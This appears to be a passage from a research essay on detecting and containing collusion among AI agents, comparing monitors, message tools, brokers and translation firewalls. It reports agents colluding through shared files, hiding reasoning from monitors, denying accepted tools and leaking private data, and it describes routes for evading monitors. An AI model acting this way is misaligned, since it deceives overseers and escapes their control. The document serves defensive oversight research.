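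The agents in the evaluation ran without OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards and automatic review, but OpenAI claims that the system-level guardrails it uses in production would have detected the attack as unsafe. This is plausible, but a break-in at another company is much easier to recognise as unsafe than a request for a missing file. OpenAI also made this judgment in hindsight, when reviewers already know what to look for. A fair test would also run the guardrails on ordinary work and count the false alarms, because the reasoning of an agent that saves a file for its own use may look much like that of the agent on May 12.

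An earlier alarm also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI staff recognised the message board on June 27 and let the run continue.

A monitor should grade the cases it flags by severity, because serious cases can rise while the overall rate stays flat, as happened with unauthorised communication in an OpenAI training run. Suppose a monitor flags 100 cases every week, and over two months the serious ones rise from five to 40. An alarm based on the total would miss the change. To detect it, the monitor has to distinguish a request for a file from a message that passes on data the agent should not have shared.

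A monitor also depends on agents writing down what they are doing. In the test where agents approved work they couldn't verify, Rose and colleagues counted 229 rounds as collusion but found collusive reasoning in only two of them. They looked at the agents' written justifications and reflections, which may omit things a full chain of thought would include. The agents may also have had no collusive plan to write down. Either way, a monitor that searched these texts for a plan would have missed nearly all the bad approvals.

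If developers penalise a model during training whenever its reasoning looks bad, it may learn to leave that reasoning out while continuing to misbehave. Rose and colleagues cite research from 2025 that found chain-of-thought monitoring fragile under this kind of pressure. Chains of thought can also contain hidden content that survives paraphrasing.

Even honest reasoning can mislead a monitor that searches for particular words. When Zeng and Rudzicz asked GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to explain their decisions about the secret tools, both often mentioned unfairness. GPT-4.1 accepted the tools anyway because of the advantage they offered, while Claude refused them. A monitor that flagged every mention of unfairness would have flagged both models. Asking agents directly isn't reliable either, since some recent models denied accepting a tool when the record showed they had.

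### Combining the methods

An operator who doesn't know which channel the agents are using can start with their results, which are often available for every agent and can be checked without finding any messages. Suppose api-worker has almost stopped rejecting the migration agent's changes. The operator can read both agents' chains of thought from that period for mentions of an agreement or a shared file. If the reasoning mentions a file, a judge can read what the agents wrote there.

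This saves work, but pairs whose results look normal never reach the second step. The operator should also read the reasoning of some agents chosen at random. An operator with access to the models' activations could use a probe to choose more agents, as long as a high score leads only to a closer look, not an accusation.

| Method | Access needed | Needs a known channel? | Main source of false alarms |
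|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads messages | The text of the messages | Yes | Agents that support the same option or coordinate for honest reasons |
| Measuring results | The agents' actions, a score or normal run for comparison, and a suspected group | No | Mistakes or luck that happen to favour the group |
| Logging accepted tools | A record of each offer and answer | Yes, it must be a tool that the harness offers | Agents that accept almost any tool but do no harm with it |
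| Probe on activations | The internal state of every agent's model | No | Agents that received an instruction to collude and refused it, or that coordinate honestly in private |
| Reading chains of thought | The agents' full reasoning | No | Agents that consider collusion but reject it, or that write notes for their own use |

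## Whether to build a separate, inspectable channel for agent messages

An operator can decide where agents' messages go and check them there, instead of searching everywhere agents might leave them. "A separate channel" can mean a message tool with its own rules, a broker between the agents, or a component inside each agent that writes its messages, and each requires a different change to the system.

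### Three proposals

The smallest change is to give agents an approved messaging tool with its own rules and log, such as Claude Code's SendMessage. The agents keep their shared folder, database and package server, so they can still pass information through those.

A broker is a program that everything one agent passes to another must go through, including files, code and database changes. To install one, the operator has to remove whatever the agents share and have the broker copy to each agent what it needs.

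The last proposal changes the agent instead of its surroundings, splitting it into one component that does the work and another that writes all the messages. Developers could then inspect or train the message-writing component without having to understand the other one.

### One message through a tool and a broker

Suppose the migration agent wants to tell api-worker that the new column is ready and that some follow-up steps are in a file. A well-designed message tool could give it this form:

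| Field | What the agent may enter | In this message |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | One agent from a list | api-worker |
| Kind | Finished, failed, question, answer or request | Finished |
| Subject | A table and column that exist in the database | customers, tenant_id |
| Attachment | A file, up to a set size | after-migration.md |
| Note | Up to 300 characters of free text | "Three customers have no tenant number yet." |

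The form has no field for the sender, because the harness fills that in from the connection that the call came through. The harness then handles the message in five steps:

1. It checks each field against the allowed values and returns an error if one doesn't match.
2. It copies the file's text into the message. Api-worker receives this copy and not the file's location, so nobody can change the steps after the check.
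3. It writes the complete message to a log on another machine, under an account that neither agent can use.
4. It releases the message at once if there is no note or attachment, and otherwise holds it until a monitor has read it.
5. It delivers the message, or tells the migration agent that it has refused to.

The notice of refusal matters because an agent may keep working while its message is on hold. *Kairos* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions before they take effect, warns that an agent not told of a refusal will continue as if its action had succeeded.

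If the operator installs only the tool, the migration agent can still leave the steps in the shared folder without sending a message. With a broker, each agent has its own folder, package cache and copy of the test database, and there is no shared folder. When the migration finishes, the broker checks the change to the table and applies it to api-worker's copy. Agents share code the same way, by submitting it to the broker.

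*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for personal data. A long-running agent keeps the user's data, and the agents that carry out tasks start with none of it. A gatekeeper checks each request they make for data against the current policy, and a filter processes their answers before the long-running agent receives them. A separate firewall checks everything the task agents exchange with the outside world.

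### The shared blackboard

A blackboard is a workspace where agents post messages for others to read. The idea goes back to Hearsay-II, an early speech-recognition system whose independent modules shared partial results through a central store. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) adapted the blackboard for experiments with language-model agents. Colosseum, the framework that measures collusion by regret, uses Terrarium's software.

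Terrarium's boards are append-only, so agents can add messages but can't change or erase them. Agents post and read through two tools, and the experimenter decides which agents belong to which board. The software logs the transcripts for later analysis.

In Colosseum, two agents share a "secret" channel that is hidden from the other agents but not from the researchers, who can compare everything the pair wrote with what they did. This is easy in the experiment because the agents discuss their plans before acting, which leaves them few other ways to communicate, whereas agents that share a package server for days have many more.

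A complete record doesn't prevent misuse. In one Terrarium test, an agent instructed not to reveal private information about other agents gave it to an agent that asked. The log would show this leak, but only a check before delivery could have stopped it. Another attack overloaded the agents' contexts and succeeded in all 30 runs, so a real channel also needs a limit on how much each agent can post.

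If every agent reads the same board, irrelevant conversations can fill the agents' contexts and make their work worse, even when all the messages are honest. Terrarium therefore divides agents among several boards. Terrarium's designers don't recommend it for real deployments, which would probably need a design that uses less memory and context.

### Translating free text into a fixed format

An operator can require its own agents to fill in a form, but an agent from another company may write whatever it likes. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, built a firewall that translates such messages before the user's assistant sees them. They define the permitted language as

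L = (K, V, T),

where K is the set of permitted fields, V gives the permitted values or the type for each field, and T sets the rules for the types. For a hotel booking, the room type might be "standard", "deluxe" or "suite", and the price has to be a number.

Suppose a travel agent writes, "Hurry, this suite is only €145 a night and three other people are looking at it." A language model first turns the message into fields, here a room type and a price. An ordinary program then deletes any field or value that L doesn't allow. Finally, the firewall replaces names with labels such as "hotel_3", so that nobody can hide an instruction in a hotel's name. The assistant receives the room type and price but not the "hurry", because there is no field for it.

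A second firewall makes the user's data less exact before the assistant receives it, for example by replacing a home address with "the Paris area".

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the firewalls on 864 attacks in which an outside agent tried to obtain private data or manipulate the assistant. The assistant was planning a trip, looking for a home or buying insurance. These are the results for GPT-5 on travel planning:

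| Protection | Attempts to get private data that succeeded | Attempts at manipulation that succeeded | Share of the task completed during manipulation attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% | 95.4% |
| Translation only | 20.7% | 1.1% | 94.5% |
| Both firewalls | 7.8% | 3.3% | 97.0% |

The difference between 1.1% and 3.3% is within the margin of error. Translation alone therefore stopped nearly all the manipulation, with little or no loss in task completion. Of the four models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro completed noticeably less of the task with both firewalls, by about four percentage points, and the margins of error overlap.

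Each firewall adds one short call to a language model per turn, while the checking program takes less than a millisecond. Producing the formats also takes some work. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model derive them from recorded conversations, and each format had between 112 and 217 fields.

In these experiments, someone else is trying to manipulate the assistant. In collusion, both agents want the hidden message to get through, and they can agree that a harmless-looking field stands for something else. If a format has 112 optional fields, the choice of which to fill in could alone carry up to 112 bits. The results are therefore much better evidence that translation prevents manipulation than that it prevents collusion.

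### Five premises

The argument that overseers of possibly colluding agents need a separate channel rests on five premises:

1. Messages are easier to check when they all pass one known point.
2. The operator can make that point the only practical route between agents.
3. A monitor can understand what passes through it.
4. Agents will use the channel.
5. The gain exceeds the cost.

A message tool can be useful even if agents have other ways to communicate, because it makes honest coordination easier to follow. A broker takes much more effort and is hard to justify if agents can easily bypass it.

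### Checking at one known point

The invented operator described earlier has agents that make 300,000 writing calls a day, including 20,000 messages. Ten of the 300,000 calls are harmful, and four of those ten are file writes. The monitor has the same error rates as before.

With a broker, most file writes stay in an agent's own folder, where no other agent can read them. If agents pass on the results of only 15,000 writes a day, the monitor has to read 35,000 items, including all ten harmful ones.

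| What the monitor reads | Items a day | Harmful items caught, on average | Harmless items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the message tool | 20,000 | 5.4 | about 200 | about 2.6% |
| All writing calls | 300,000 | 9 | about 3,000 | about 0.3% |
| Everything that passes the broker | 35,000 | 9 | about 350 | about 2.5% |

In this example, with the broker, the monitor catches as many harmful items as it would by reading every writing call, and it raises about a ninth as many false alarms. The advantage would be smaller if agents passed on most of what they wrote.

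The objection to a separate channel is that people may trust it too much. If the monitor finds nothing wrong for a month, a manager may conclude that the agents aren't colluding, although they may be communicating elsewhere. In their 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating narrowly on protection mechanisms "may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole".

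An operator can guard against this, for example, by having staff leave harmless test notes in places where agents aren't supposed to write and counting how many the monitor reports. If it reports all of 50 randomly placed notes, its miss rate for notes of that kind is probably below 6%. The test doesn't cover routes that nobody thought to try.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, made the same point about teams that test a system by trying to break into it. It argues that if a team fails, the system's security is still unknown.

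The operator can also pose as one agent and see whether another responds to an improper proposal. Schroeder de Witt notes that this stops working once agents can authenticate their messages, because the operator can no longer pass as a partner. An operator could keep this test by having the broker hold the keys and sign messages on the agents' behalf. The operator would then have to protect those keys carefully, since anyone who stole them could impersonate every agent.

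### Complete mediation

To make the channel the only practical route, an operator has to meet a standard that computer security researchers set in the 1970s. Anderson's report describes a "reference monitor", which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what it may do. The mechanism that does this has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
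- It runs every time, without exceptions.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system, which also acted on users' behalf, ran with this check off. The operating system could not itself serve as the reference monitor because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely.

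Saltzer and Schroeder call the second requirement complete mediation. They require the system to check that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and to reliably identify who made each request. A broker must therefore prevent a restored backup or an administrator's script from copying one agent's files into another's folder without a check.

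A monitor's coverage depends on where it runs. According to *Kairos*, a monitor that examines tool calls sees only the actions an agent declares. If an agent runs a program, for example, the monitor sees the command but may not see every file the program opens. *Kairos* proposes instead to run the agent in isolation and put the monitor on the host machine, which all the agent's input and output must pass through.

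*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a check on system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. It can block a single harmful request while the rest of the tool's work continues. When its preset rules don't cover a request, a language model decides whether the request is necessary and safe.

This would be hard to reconcile with Anderson's third requirement, because nobody can test every response a language model might give. It is safer to have an ordinary program enforce fixed limits and let the language model only add refusals. The translation firewall works in a similar way, with a simple program checking whatever its language model produces.

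AgentBouncer also saves each decision for the rest of the run, and the model can extend an approval from one file to its whole folder. That saves time, but Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism about remembered decisions because circumstances can change. If api-worker has approval for a folder, it may be able to read a file that another agent puts there an hour later.

Even a developer who aims for complete mediation can miscount the routes. *Governed MCP* (2026), a design that checks agents' tool calls in the core of an operating system, originally claimed to check all 123 paths between agents and the system, but withdrew that claim after a rebuilt test in July 2026 counted 59 paths and found checks on 43 of them. The checks covered every path through the main tool interfaces, but six known gaps remained in the system calls.

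Even with better engineering, complete mediation can only check whether an agent has permission for an action, not what the action means to another agent. If api-worker may install packages, the reference monitor will approve every installation, including one that api-worker makes as a signal. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore recommend sharing as few mechanisms as possible, because each one could carry information between users. A broker needs to limit shared mechanisms as well as check actions, and agents will still be able to pass a little information through timing and the content it approves.

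How close an operator can get depends largely on what the agents can do. Anderson concluded that the computers of 1972 could safely serve users with different security clearances if the users could only submit queries or exchange messages, but not if they could write and run their own programs. The same distinction applies to agents, since an operator can list everything six fixed tools do but not everything a command line allows.

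Anderson also thought that adding protection to a system after it was built was unlikely to secure it. If an operator's agents already share a codebase, credentials and a database, adding a broker would probably require a redesign.

### When messages move elsewhere

If an operator builds a separate channel, agents with something to hide have a reason to avoid it, and the monitor may be left with only the harmless messages. Supporters of the channel reply that any message sent elsewhere then becomes a warning sign, whatever it contains.

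This reply works well for a broker but badly for a tool. If the agents still share a folder, they may open one another's files 50,000 times a day during normal work. Ten harmful exchanges among those would be one in 5,000, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest. With a broker, no agent has any reason to open another's folder. If ten agents try it in a day and two more do so because of a configuration error, ten of the twelve alarms are real, and the monitor can raise them without interpreting any messages.

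Saltzer and Schroeder discuss reliably recording a breach instead of preventing it. They compare this to putting a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can easily break into but not without leaving damage. They explain that computer systems rarely rely on this approach because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage, and a skilled attacker can undo the changes and alter the records.

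In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents had gained administrator access to the server that held their messages. A record of forbidden traffic is therefore useful only if the operator keeps the agents from accessing it. The operator also has to decide beforehand what will happen when an alarm goes off. At OpenAI, staff let the run continue after an alert, and an automatic pause might have achieved more.

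### Understanding what passes

A monitor that receives every message may still misjudge them. In Colosseum, the judge could read the secret messages between two agents, but its scores were a poor indicator of whether the two gained an advantage over the other agents.

Nakamura and colleagues also report that auditing the pair's secret channel significantly reduced collusion, as did verifying agents' claims before other agents relied on them. They recommend using a shared record of the facts to check claims that affect how agents divide up work, instead of accepting another agent's word. For example, if one agent says that another is away all week, a broker could check the calendar.

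Typed fields make such checks easier but don't guarantee that the contents are true. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that an outside agent can enter an invented price in a valid field. They add that their firewall may make this problem worse by removing pushy wording that might have made the assistant suspicious.

About three-quarters of the manipulation attempts that still succeeded, mostly in insurance, involved offering a genuine product that the user didn't need. The format couldn't exclude these offers because they were legitimate messages.

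Restricted formats can also remove content that agents need. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect their method to work best where a designer can list most possible values, as in travel or insurance. In programming and other open-ended work, more of a message has to be free text, and replacing that text with labels may make the message less useful.

Suppose the migration agent writes that a test fails because tenant_id is empty for customers who joined before 2019. The broker could replace "tenant_id" with "column_1" and put the real name back when api-worker runs a query. But the broker has no field for the explanation, which api-worker needs to fix the test.

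A free-text field for exceptions solves this only if agents rarely need it. If one message in 50 has a note, a monitor or a person can read each note carefully, but if nearly every message has one, the form does little more than label the messages.

### Whether agents will use the channel

If OpenAI is right that its collaboration tool led models to improvise other channels, adding a sanctioned message tool for oversight could make the problem worse, because agents may become more inclined to write to one another outside it.

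The evidence for this effect is thin. Even if the effect is real, operators still have reason to give the tool to models that have already learned to collaborate, wherever their work requires coordination, because those models improvised when it was missing. The risk is greater for developers, who decide what a model learns. They could include training runs without the tool and make sure that messages sent by other routes never help an agent earn a reward.

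An agent also needs a reason to prefer the sanctioned channel. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend making protection mechanisms easy to use, so that people apply them routinely. They had human users in mind, but an agent that gets better results from quick, simple tools may respond the same way. If a message takes 20 minutes to arrive and a shared file takes a second, the agent has a reason to use the file. The broker should therefore release routine messages immediately and hold only unusual ones.

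The channel should also let agents ask a person for help, since some agents on OpenAI's message board saw no easy way to reach one. A form could include "I can't complete this task" as a message type and a staff member as a recipient. Some agents would probably still look for help elsewhere, especially if the staff member told them to keep trying.

An operator can measure whether agents use the channel by checking its log for the information they hand over to each other. When api-worker starts to rely on a new column, for example, the log should show that it learned about the column through a message or a database update from the broker. If more and more handovers have no matching entry, the agents have another source of information.

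### Whether the gain exceeds the cost

If the harness already has a message tool, using it adds fairly little work and expense. The operator has to design a form, store the log and pay for a monitor to read the messages. A broker also requires duplicate folders, caches and databases, and agents spend time waiting.

In the invented example, the broker catches 3.6 more harmful items a day than a monitor that reads only the message tool. It also produces about 150 more false alarms. At five minutes each and $40 an hour, reviewing those costs $500 a day. If the duplicate systems cost another $1,500, the broker pays for itself when an average harmful item would do at least

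$2,000 / 3.6 ≈ $560

of damage. An operator whose agents handle medical records or payments could easily exceed that figure. A team that builds a prototype with test data probably wouldn't.

The figure also depends on how many of the ten harmful items would have avoided the message tool. If only one did, the broker would catch 0.9 more harmful items a day, and the figure would rise to about $2,200.

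An operator can reduce waiting by letting agents continue while the broker checks what they have done. *Kairos* describes a system that does this by keeping an agent's changes in a staging area and making them final only after the check. If violations are rare, this is faster than stopping the agent before each action, because the system seldom has to discard work. It saves less time when api-worker can't start without the migration agent's result.

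### A component that alone writes messages

The proposal to put the separation inside the agent has a precedent in DIAL, a method Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2016 for training several neural networks to solve a task together. Each network has one output for its action and another for its message. During training, the message is a number that passes directly into the receiving network, and the receiver's errors also adjust the sender. The sender therefore learns to send whatever helps the receiver do better.

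CommNet, which Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues presented the same year, is simpler. Each agent receives a list of numbers, the average of the other agents' internal states, and uses it to compute its own next state.

Both methods have a separate channel at a known point, so a researcher can record everything that passes through it. But the training rewards only success at the task, so the networks may send numbers that a person can't interpret. In a small puzzle, someone may be able to work out the code by comparing messages with the situations in which they were sent, but they would have to start again if further training changed the code.

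Language models normally write to one another in text, which people can at least read. Since 2025, researchers have also developed methods that let one model pass its internal state to another. In Cache-to-Cache, for example, the sender passes its key-value cache, the numbers a model stores as it processes a text so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This can save the time the sender would spend writing and preserve details that a short text would leave out. An operator who logs the exchange can prove which model sent something and when, but can't read what it sent.

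A developer who wants a readable component would have to make readability a separate goal. One option is to translate the working component's notes into plain English with a language model that stays fixed during training for the task. If developers trained the two components together and rewarded only joint success, the translating model might learn to use phrases that have special meanings for other agents. Schroeder de Witt argues more generally that overseers can't assume the channels left to capable agents will remain readable.

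The writer can report only what it receives from the working component, however clear its messages are. If that component falsely records that the tests passed, the writer will produce a clear but false message. The working component could also bypass the writer by saving a file where another agent will find it. To be effective, the proposal therefore needs to surround the agent with a broker that would also work without the proposal.

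### Where each proposal fits

A message tool with its own log suits most teams of agents that already share a workspace and whose mistakes are easy to reverse, such as the two agents on the migration. It takes little effort to add and helps people work out what happened, but the operator can't rely on it to protect against agents that try to hide their messages.

The case for a broker is strongest where agents have no need to communicate, as in OpenAI's cyber evaluations. Each agent there had its own task, so the operator could have given each one a separate package cache and blocked everything else. This would not have blocked any useful messages, and any attempt to reach another agent would have been a clear warning sign. The same applies to training runs where agents have separate tasks.

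A broker is also reasonable for agents that have a few fixed tools and handle sensitive data, such as those processing insurance claims. When the other agent belongs to another company, the operator can add a firewall that translates its messages into a fixed format, as long as the work is predictable enough for one.

Putting a broker between programming agents that run arbitrary commands on the same code is much harder. The operator could start with the agents that can do the most damage. Nakamura and colleagues recommend stricter access controls or independent checks for agents like these, such as the one in charge of shared supplies in their simulated hospital. In the migration example, the operator might put a broker around the one agent that can change the live database and let the others keep their shared folder and a message tool.

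A separate component for writing messages is still a research topic. Only developers with access to a model's internals can add one, and they would first have to show that its messages stay readable and accurate after training. Customers who use someone else's model can still avoid systems in which agents exchange internal states instead of text.
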